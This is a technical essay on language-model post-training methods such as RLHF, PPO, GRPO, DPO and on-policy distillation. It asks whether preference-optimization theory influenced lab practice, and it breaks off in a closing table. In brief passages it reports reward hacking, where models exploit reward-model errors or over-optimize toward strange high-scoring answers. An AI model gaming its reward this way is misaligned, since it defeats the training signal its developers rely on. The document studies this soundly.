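# Post-training secrecy and the limits of judging theory's influence on practice

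## Post-training and its main algorithms

Post-training is everything that developers do to make a language model useful and well behaved after it has learned to predict text. The earlier stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), a base model that receives the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" fills in George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained version answers in two sentences and stops.

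A large academic literature studies one part of post-training, learning from preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a typical result in *The Importance of Online Data*, which compares offline methods, which train on a fixed collection of answer pairs, with online methods, in which the model writes new answers during training and a scoring system grades them. The paper shows that offline methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the fixed collection covers the answers of every model that training could produce. For online methods, it is enough that the data cover the answers of models close to the starting one.

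If a company releases a top-ranked model and reveals that it trained the model with an online method, outsiders still can't tell from this whether the theorem influenced that choice. Its researchers may have read the paper, but they may also have kept doing what OpenAI had published in 2022, or tried both methods and kept the better one. Song and colleagues cite several experimental papers that had already found that online methods performed better, so a team could have made the same choice without the theorem. The makers of the strongest models seldom disclose even which method they used. The same question arises with newer theorems, such as the proof in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) that two methods often described as equivalent can produce different models.

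### The InstructGPT pipeline

Much of this theory is based on the pipeline OpenAI used to turn its base model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline, which relied on about 40 hired contractors and had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it used about 13,000 prompts.
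2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, over 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people liked better.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the model toward higher scores. No human labelled anything at this stage.

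The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

The reward model is the weakest part of the process, and a good deal of the theory is about its errors. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. Step three still trains the model to maximize a noisy estimate of what people want.

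### From comparisons to a score

A ranking contains no numbers, but reinforcement learning needs one number per answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

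$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. The formula also assumes that preferences are not circular, meaning that people don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Song and colleagues say they make this assumption to simplify their analysis. A theorem that relies on it applies to real labellers only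 to the extent that their choices fit it.

### Reward minus distance

In step three the model does not simply maximize the score. It maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, called the policy, and the average is over prompts and the answers $\pi$ generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average, over answers generated by $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. An answer that has become twice as likely contributes about 0.69. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective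 penalizes this difference.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so a policy optimized hard enough against it will find strange answers that score well but that no person would choose. Even with the penalty, their models got worse on some public benchmarks, and the team reduced that decline by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the last stage of training.

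Measuring the KL distance between a model and its reference takes fresh answers from the current model. An online method generates these answers during training, so it can limit the distance directly. DPO starts from the same objective but trains only on stored pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh answers. Song and colleagues proved that when the stored data have gaps, a model trained this way can end up at an infinite KL distance from its reference.

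### PPO and GRPO

The objective defines what to maximize but not how. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed one method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, using simulated robots and Atari games rather than chatbots. In a language model, each action is the choice of a token, which is a word or piece of a word. PPO gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

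The model takes several training steps on each batch of answers, and the batch fits the model less well after each step, so the model can overshoot. To discourage this, PPO removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far. With the common setting of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage that starts at a probability of 10% brings no further gain above 12%. Schulman and colleagues tested the algorithm with and without this limit on seven robot tasks, using a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best result scores 1. It averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

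To measure whether an answer is better than expected, PPO uses an additional network, the value model, which predicts the future reward from an unfinished answer. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the value model. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's average score as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

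$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a model gives four answers to a maths problem and two are right (scoring 1) and two wrong (scoring 0), the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. If only one is right, its advantage rises to about +1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In the basic form of the algorithm, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

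The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, since an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 samples for each question. They kept PPO's limit on step size and moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

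Their scores still came from a learned reward model. GRPO works with any source of scores, so a lab's use of it is no evidence about whether the lab trains on preferences.

### Checking instead of judging

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so there is no need to predict what people would prefer. The name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly released recipe. The objective is still reward minus a KL penalty, but the reward model is replaced by a function that returns a fixed number (10 in *Tulu 3*) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An answer counted as correct if its final number matched the known solution, or if the text followed an instruction that a program can test.

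The gains were modest at first. An 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through DPO rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths problems, and its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. A more informative experiment added the reward model's scores to the correctness check, which made the results noisier and, on the maths test, worse. Over-optimization remained a problem, since the models' average scores usually fell as they drifted further from their starting point.

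RLVR does not use preference comparisons, so there is no Bradley-Terry model to fit and no labeller whose preferences might be circular. Results about the KL-penalized objective still apply at this stage, but results about how well a set of preference pairs covers the possible answers do not.

### How the centre of post-training moved

How much a theory of preferences could have mattered therefore depends on the year. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) divides the period since 2022 by the type of recipe in use. This division is a reasonable guide, though it is based mostly on developers who publish their methods.

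The InstructGPT pipeline, run once or repeatedly, was standard through 2022 and 2023. In 2024 pipelines gained more stages but used simpler optimizers. Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, using a reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers and DPO to train on preferences, with no online reinforcement learning. During these years, training after supervised fine-tuning relied mostly on preferences, and every team had to choose between DPO and online training, so a theorem comparing the two was relevant to practice.

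In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning central to its post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that was trained with GRPO directly after pretraining, with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit errors in them, a failure known as reward hacking. The final version, R1, was also trained with a preference-based reward to make it more helpful in general use, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, again for fear of reward hacking. Another DeepSeek model, acting as judge, produced the 66,000 comparisons used for the helpfulness score. Step counts are a crude measure of importance,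 since a short stage can greatly change a model's manner. Still, a theorem about preferences applied to much less of this recipe than it would have in 2022.

Post-training recipes changed again in 2026. Training one model on mathematics, programming and web search together tends to improve one skill while weakening another, which *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls the see-saw effect. Xiaomi instead trained separate specialists and merged them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, writes its own answers, and the specialist in that field, the teacher, gives its own probability for each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 20%, training raises that probability when the teacher gives 40% and lowers it when the teacher gives 10%. Each token gets its own signal, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer one score.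 The merged model matched or beat its best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks, but fell 6.3 points short on BrowseComp, a test of web search.

Others adopted the pattern within months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than ten teachers, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as further examples. However, Lambert and Timbers list Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among recent models whose published recipes lack it.

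Human preferences enter these recipes mainly while the specialists are being trained, and often in a different form. For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped the conventional reward model. The model itself grades answers against written criteria, with help from a small set of human annotations. A theorem about fitting Bradley-Terry scores does not obviously apply to such a recipe. The broader question of whether to train on fresh or stored answers is still relevant, since the student learns from what it writes itself, but the most closely related theory is different. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* places its method in the tradition of interactive imitation learning and cites a 2011 paper by Ross and colleagues, which proved guarantees for learners that receive corrections on their own behaviour. Anyone who looks only for traces of preference theory in a 2026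 model may therefore miss the more relevant theory.

The same timeline is partly guesswork for the closed labs. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Lambert also lists the latest GPT models among those that use multi-teacher distillation, but cites no OpenAI document for this.

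## What preference-optimization theory predicts

A recipe influenced by a theorem may contain something the theorem recommends, such as an extra term in the loss, a different source of answers or a missing division. A few of these traces are so specific that a team would be unlikely to arrive at them any other way. Most are less specific, because theory often recommends what experimenters were already doing. This section starts with the derivation of DPO because most of the later results describe a condition under which one of its steps fails.

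### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the objective that RLHF already used, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the reference model. For a single prompt $x$, it is a sum over all possible answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

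$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\pi(y|x)}$$

The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't add up to 1 over all answers. Call its total $Z(x)$ and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta} = \log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

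Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one answer scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

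Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Read this way, any policy doubles as a reward model. Its implicit score for an answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a constant for the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains nothing except the policy and the reference model. Training then means searching for the policy that makes the recorded choices most likely. For a pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, let $z_w$ and $z_l$ be the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$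 of the two answers, that is, how many times more likely each has become. The loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log z_w - \log z_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.

The gradient of this loss pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is stronger when the implicit scores order the pair badly. Its weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as the preferred answer's score rises further above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that models could degenerate without this weight.

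The derivation assumes that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent $\pi^*$, and that the data are sufficient to identify it. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing text and responding in dialogue.

A recipe that uses DPO is easy to recognize from its stored answer pairs, frozen reference model and $\beta$. In this one case the theory and the method are hard to separate, because the loss was derived algebraically from the theory. A team could well decide by trial and error to do without a reward model, but it would be unlikely to arrive at this exact formula that way. But using the formula doesn't mean the team believed the theory's assumptions. DPO is also simpler to run than PPO and takes less compute, which is reason enough to try it.

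### Near-certain preferences and IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty does not restrain the policy when one answer always beats another. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 100% only if the gap between the two answers' scores is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of the penalty's weight, $\beta$.

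This matters even if people are rarely unanimous, because a dataset can look unanimous when people are not. Suppose 80% of people prefer one answer. Three labellers will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and with only one label per pair, the observed preference is always 100%. The paper therefore treats overfitting as a real risk for language models, where the number of possible answers is enormous and most pairs occur once.

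Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the fault to a transformation hidden in both RLHF and DPO. When Bradley-Terry holds, both methods in effect maximize the average log-odds of winning. Log-odds grow without limit near certainty. Raising a win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. After some algebra this also becomes a loss on stored pairs:

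$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss always falls further as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a fixed target. With $\beta = 0.1$ (the paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$), the target is 5, which means that the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one should grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and then stop.

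When two answers start out equally likely and one is always preferred, IPO gives the preferred answer a probability of 62% if $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% if $\beta = 0.1$, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases. The paper's small simulations, with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair, showed the same pattern. DPO put all its probability on the answer that won both of its comparisons, at every strength of the penalty. It also pushed the probability of answers with no recorded wins toward zero, which is more worrying in practice because a small dataset contains many such answers.

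These predictions describe where training ends up if it runs long enough. The DPO gradient shrinks as the gap grows, and a team that stops after one pass over the data may never get close to the degenerate solution. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard defence. They also suggest that RLHF is less affected because its separately trained reward model tends to underfit, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. They did not test IPO on language models.

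Later work found gaps in the fix. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not how far either probability moves. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can reach zero IPO loss and still rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. For example, if the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a 148-fold correction still leaves it almost seven times as likely.

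A squared loss with the target $1/(2\beta)$ would be strong evidence that a team knew this analysis. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first posted it in October 2023, less than five months after DPO appeared, so it was available to almost everyone who adopted DPO. Shorter training or several labels per pair would also fit its advice, but any team that watches its validation scores might do either without having read the analysis.

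### Preferences that no score can represent

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as long as some finite set of scores fits those choices best. The poor fit therefore causes the same error in both methods.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people choose answer A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each result corresponds to a score gap of 1, so Bradley-Terry requires a gap of 2 between A and C, which means people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually do so 73% of the time, no set of scores fits, even though the preferences aren't circular and everyone can agree that A is best and C worst. The paper adds the three log-odds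 around the triangle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which here gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and calls the result the curl. Averaging the square of the curl over random triples gives a measure that equals zero exactly when Bradley-Terry holds.

The paper then splits DPO's error into three parts. The first comes from the limits of the network and shrinks as the network grows. The second comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks with more data. The third comes from curl, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it. Under extra assumptions about boundedness, Wills and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the loss proportional to this third part, so it reflects a real loss and not just a weakness of the proof. They contrast this with work by Gopalan and colleagues (2026), who studied the opposite case, in which preferences follow Bradley-Terry but the network cannot represent the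 policy they imply.

A team that took this seriously would collect all three comparisons among triples of answers, which a dataset of isolated pairs cannot supply. It might also replace the single score with a judge that compares two answers directly, but direct comparison has practical appeal too, so only the triples would suggest the theory's influence. The paper dates from October 2026, so it could not have influenced any earlier recipe.

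### Coverage

Even when Bradley-Terry holds and preferences are far from certain, DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. The coverage theorem by Song and colleagues describes what can happen to answers outside that dataset.

The reference model covers a policy with constant $C$ if no answer is more than $C$ times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Global coverage requires this of every policy that training could produce, while local coverage requires it only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model. In both cases the data consist of answers sampled from the reference model, so labellers almost never see an answer that the model almost never gives.

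Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The preference data compare only the first two, and a policy fits the data best when it makes the first answer three times as likely as the second. A policy with probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0% does that, and so does one with 30%, 10% and 60%. Both have the same DPO loss, because the loss does not depend on the third answer's probability. But the second policy's KL distance from the reference model is infinite, and the data contain no evidence about whether its most likely answer is good.

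RLHF escapes this under one extra assumption, that the reward model's scores stay within some bound $R'$. Song and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because teams routinely clip or normalize rewards. The KL distance of the trained policy then cannot exceed $2R'/\beta$, since a greater distance would cost more than any reward could repay. The policy stays in the region where local coverage is enough. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's answers, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

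$$C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}$$

and $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{global}}$.

The negative half of the theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a policy can fit the data well and still be infinitely bad, but not that gradient descent will find such a policy. Real language models also give every text at least a tiny probability, so the distance is very large rather than infinite. In the positive half, Song and colleagues did not show that online methods need local coverage, though they conjecture that a weaker condition, covering only the best policy, is not enough.

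*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey with a decision guide for practitioners, states that online methods need only "partial coverage", which it defines as covering the optimal policy. Song and colleagues conjecture that this condition is insufficient. A practitioner who learned the theorem from the survey would still be advised to train online, but on the basis of a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

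Following the advice is weak evidence of the theorem's influence, since teams were training online before it appeared. Gathering stored answers from many different models is also common practice. Song and colleagues derived a more distinctive method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and also samples fresh answers from the current model. These fresh answers are not labeled or scored, and are used only to measure and penalize the KL distance. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL distance from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still trailed PPO. If a lab's DPO stage generated fresh answers but did not label them, this analysis would be the most likely explanation.

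### Chi-squared regularization

Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local version of coverage has a weakness, because a small KL distance does not prevent a huge change in the probability of a single answer. If training raises the probability of some strange answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred, this adds only about 0.16 to the KL distance, because the formula multiplies the logarithm of the ten-million-fold increase by 0.01. Yet the reward model was almost certainly never trained on an answer like it, so its score is close to a guess.

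*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a main cause of over-optimization. It proposes using the chi-squared divergence instead, which averages the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ itself rather than its logarithm. The strange answer would contribute 100,000 to that average. The chi-squared divergence suits the problem because it also measures how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's answers carries over to another policy's answers. Penalizing it amounts to pessimism, a principle from older reinforcement-learning theory under which a learner rates options lower the less it knows about them.

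To turn this into a loss on stored pairs, Huang and colleagues repeated the DPO derivation with both penalties at once. They kept the KL term for a technical reason: with chi-squared alone, the best policy can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step that solves for the reward fails. The result, which they call χPO, replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with

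$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

and clips the difference between the two answers' scores to a fixed range.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalized optimum can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, while the mixed penalty lowers that limit to about 11, up to a constant factor. In exchange for this tighter limit, χPO has a much better guarantee. The number of comparisons it needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce. Huang and colleagues also construct an example in which DPO fails at every setting of $\beta$, because the penalty is either too weak to prevent over-optimization or too strong for the model to learn much.

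The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a network that can represent the optimal policy. For preferences that don't follow Bradley-Terry, the paper proves that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee. The bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. With $R = 5$, this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem describes how the error scales but can't be used to estimate how much data is needed. In practice, if every token of a 200-token answer becomes just 5% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000, while its logarithm is 9.8. The extra term is therefore negligible when an answer's probability has fallen but dominates when every token has become even slightly more likely, which makes the clipping more important than it looks.

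A lab that adopted χPO would have the unusual term $z + \log z$ in its loss, which is hard to imagine anyone finding by tinkering. A lab that took only the broader lesson, that the usual penalty is too weak, would leave much less specific evidence, such as a larger $\beta$ or earlier stopping.

Huang and colleagues also warn about a popular fix for DPO, which adds a supervised term so that the model keeps imitating answers from the reference model. Earlier papers had proved guarantees for this combination, but only for convex sets of policies, and the policies a language model can represent don't form a convex set. They showed that the guarantee fails without convexity. A supervised term in a DPO recipe could therefore reflect the earlier theory, but teams also had another reason to add one.

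### When both answers become less likely

That other reason is likelihood displacement, a side effect of DPO in which the preferred answer can lose probability during training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gave the effect its name. It can happen because the loss depends on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, not on how probable either one ends up.

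For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 10% each. The table compares two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Rejected answer | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| All other answers | 80% | 94.5% | 78% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

In run 1, the preferred answer keeps half of its probability, so its log-ratio is $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The rejected answer keeps a twentieth, so its log-ratio is $\log 0.05 = -3.00$. The difference is 2.30, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.23. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.23) = 0.585$, down from the 0.693 at which every DPO run starts. In run 2, the log-ratios are $0.69$ and $-1.61$. The difference is again 2.30, so the loss is the same, even though run 1 has moved 14.5 percentage points of probability to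 answers that no labeller compared.

The two runs get different losses when the loss includes a term that rewards the model for raising the preferred answer's own probability. With a weight of 0.2 on $-\log\pi(y_w|x)$, the total loss starts at 1.15, then rises to 1.18 in run 1 and falls to 0.91 in run 2. Llama 3's recipe includes a term of this kind.

According to the summary in *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), Razin and colleagues can predict the risk that a real run will resemble run 1 from how similar the model's internal states are for the preferred and rejected answers. Roughly, if those states are similar, an update that makes one answer less likely also makes the other less likely. *ECHO* also cites a proof by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that losses based on a margin between two answers tie their gradients together in this way.

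A fall in the preferred answer's probability isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers, the third of which is the best but is missing from the data. Each answer has two features, and the second answer is an equal mixture of the first and third. Let the rewards be 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the reverse order, which would make the missing answer the worst; these values match its description.) The model can learn which feature people prefer from comparisons between the first two answers, and extrapolate to the third. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the missing answer a probability of 98.9%, so both answers in the data lose almost all of theirs, as they should. In a simulation with 100 answers described by 16 features each, DPO and online reinforcement learning both behaved this way.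 When Song and colleagues removed the shared features, so that learning about one answer gave no information about the rest, DPO instead raised the probability of unseen answers regardless of their quality. A falling probability for the preferred answer is therefore not enough to diagnose a failed run without knowing which answers gained probability.

In October 2026 Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four driving decisions, using a loss that compares the answers' average log-probability per token. The trained model picked the best answer in 99.5% of unseen lists. But when it generated text, it mostly repeated a meaningless fragment, "textt", which had absorbed 89% of the probability that training moved away from the answers. The cause was a shift in the model's internal states that was nearly the same for good and bad answers. In four models that collapsed this way, the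 shift lowered both answers' average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 units but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on the loss. Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed under this loss.

Standard DPO did not collapse. The same kind of shift was present, but it was too weakly aligned with any one token to dominate the output. The experiments therefore extend the theory of displacement to an extreme case but do not show that ordinary DPO runs are at risk. In that case, the usual fix of adding a supervised term on the preferred answer did not prevent the collapse, but subtracting the shared shift when computing the loss did, at least in the main experiment.

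Anyone who plots the probability of the preferred answer during a DPO run can see it fall, and adding a supervised term is an obvious fix to try, so a lab could do this without knowing the theory. Filtering a dataset by the similarity of the two answers' internal states would be much clearer evidence of influence from Razin and colleagues, and subtracting a shared shift would similarly suggest the influence of Li and colleagues.

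### When online training should help at all

The coverage theorem explains why online training can beat DPO, but it assumes that the reward model is about as accurate as DPO's implicit scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) questions whether online training should have any advantage, since a reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO and sampling fresh answers adds no information about what people want. If policies and reward functions correspond one to one, as in the DPO derivation, then RLHF, which fits the reward first and optimizes it afterwards, leads to the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

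To explain why online methods nevertheless tend to win in experiments, the paper proposes that one of the assumptions fails because judging is often easier than writing. A fairly simple function may be enough to recognize a good summary, while producing one takes a far more complicated one. Simple functions need fewer examples to learn. Training a reward model first, and then searching only for policies that score well on it, rules out many complicated policies that would fit the same comparisons but generalize badly, whereas DPO has to search among all of them.

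Song and colleagues had suggested something similar when they couldn't explain why PPO still outperformed HyPO. They thought the learned reward function might generalize better. The two accounts are compatible but have different practical implications. If coverage is the whole problem, better data or a KL penalty on fresh answers should close the gap. If it matters that judging answers is easier than writing them, the gap should persist even with good data and disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proved in 2026 that the two methods can produce different models, which further suggests that the original equivalence depends heavily on its conditions.

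A lab acting on the argument would use online training where answers are easy to check and might settle for DPO elsewhere. Many recipes fit this pattern, but a team would make the same choices without any theory, because online rewards are reliable and easy to obtain when answers are easy to check.

### Two biases in GRPO

The best-known theoretical criticism of the reinforcement learning that has become central since early 2025 is in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Liu, Chen and colleagues. The paper compares GRPO's update rule with the plain gradient of the expected reward and shows that the rule includes two divisions that don't belong there. Because this is a calculation about the update rule, it needs no assumptions about human choices.

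GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long. Among right answers, short ones get a stronger push per token. Theory therefore predicts that wrong answers will grow longer during training for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. This may explain some of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Some of that growth may still be useful, but the calculation alone can't show how much.

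The other is the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half of 64 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles every advantage. If only one is right, or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.124 and the division multiplies every advantage by about 8. Questions the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right thus get about four times the weight of questions it gets right half the time, although nobody chose that weighting.

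The proposed correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions and keeps only the subtraction of the group's average. Experiments are needed to tell whether this helps, because a biased update isn't necessarily worse. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps update sizes similar across questions, which can make training more stable, and a rare success on a hard question may deserve extra weight.

The trace is easy to spot in a published loss function, where a fixed constant replaces the answer's length and the standard deviation is gone. Finding both changes would suggest that the team had read the analysis. A change to the length term alone is weaker evidence, because engineers who see wrong answers keep getting longer have good reason to experiment with that term anyway.

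### Advice and traces

The last column of the table gives a judgment, not a measurement, of whether a team would plausibly produce the trace by trial and error without knowing the theory.

| Result | Advice | Trace in a recipe | Also from trial and error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO derivation | Train directly on answer pairs | The DPO loss, with a frozen reference model | Unlikely for the exact loss; yes for dropping the reward model |
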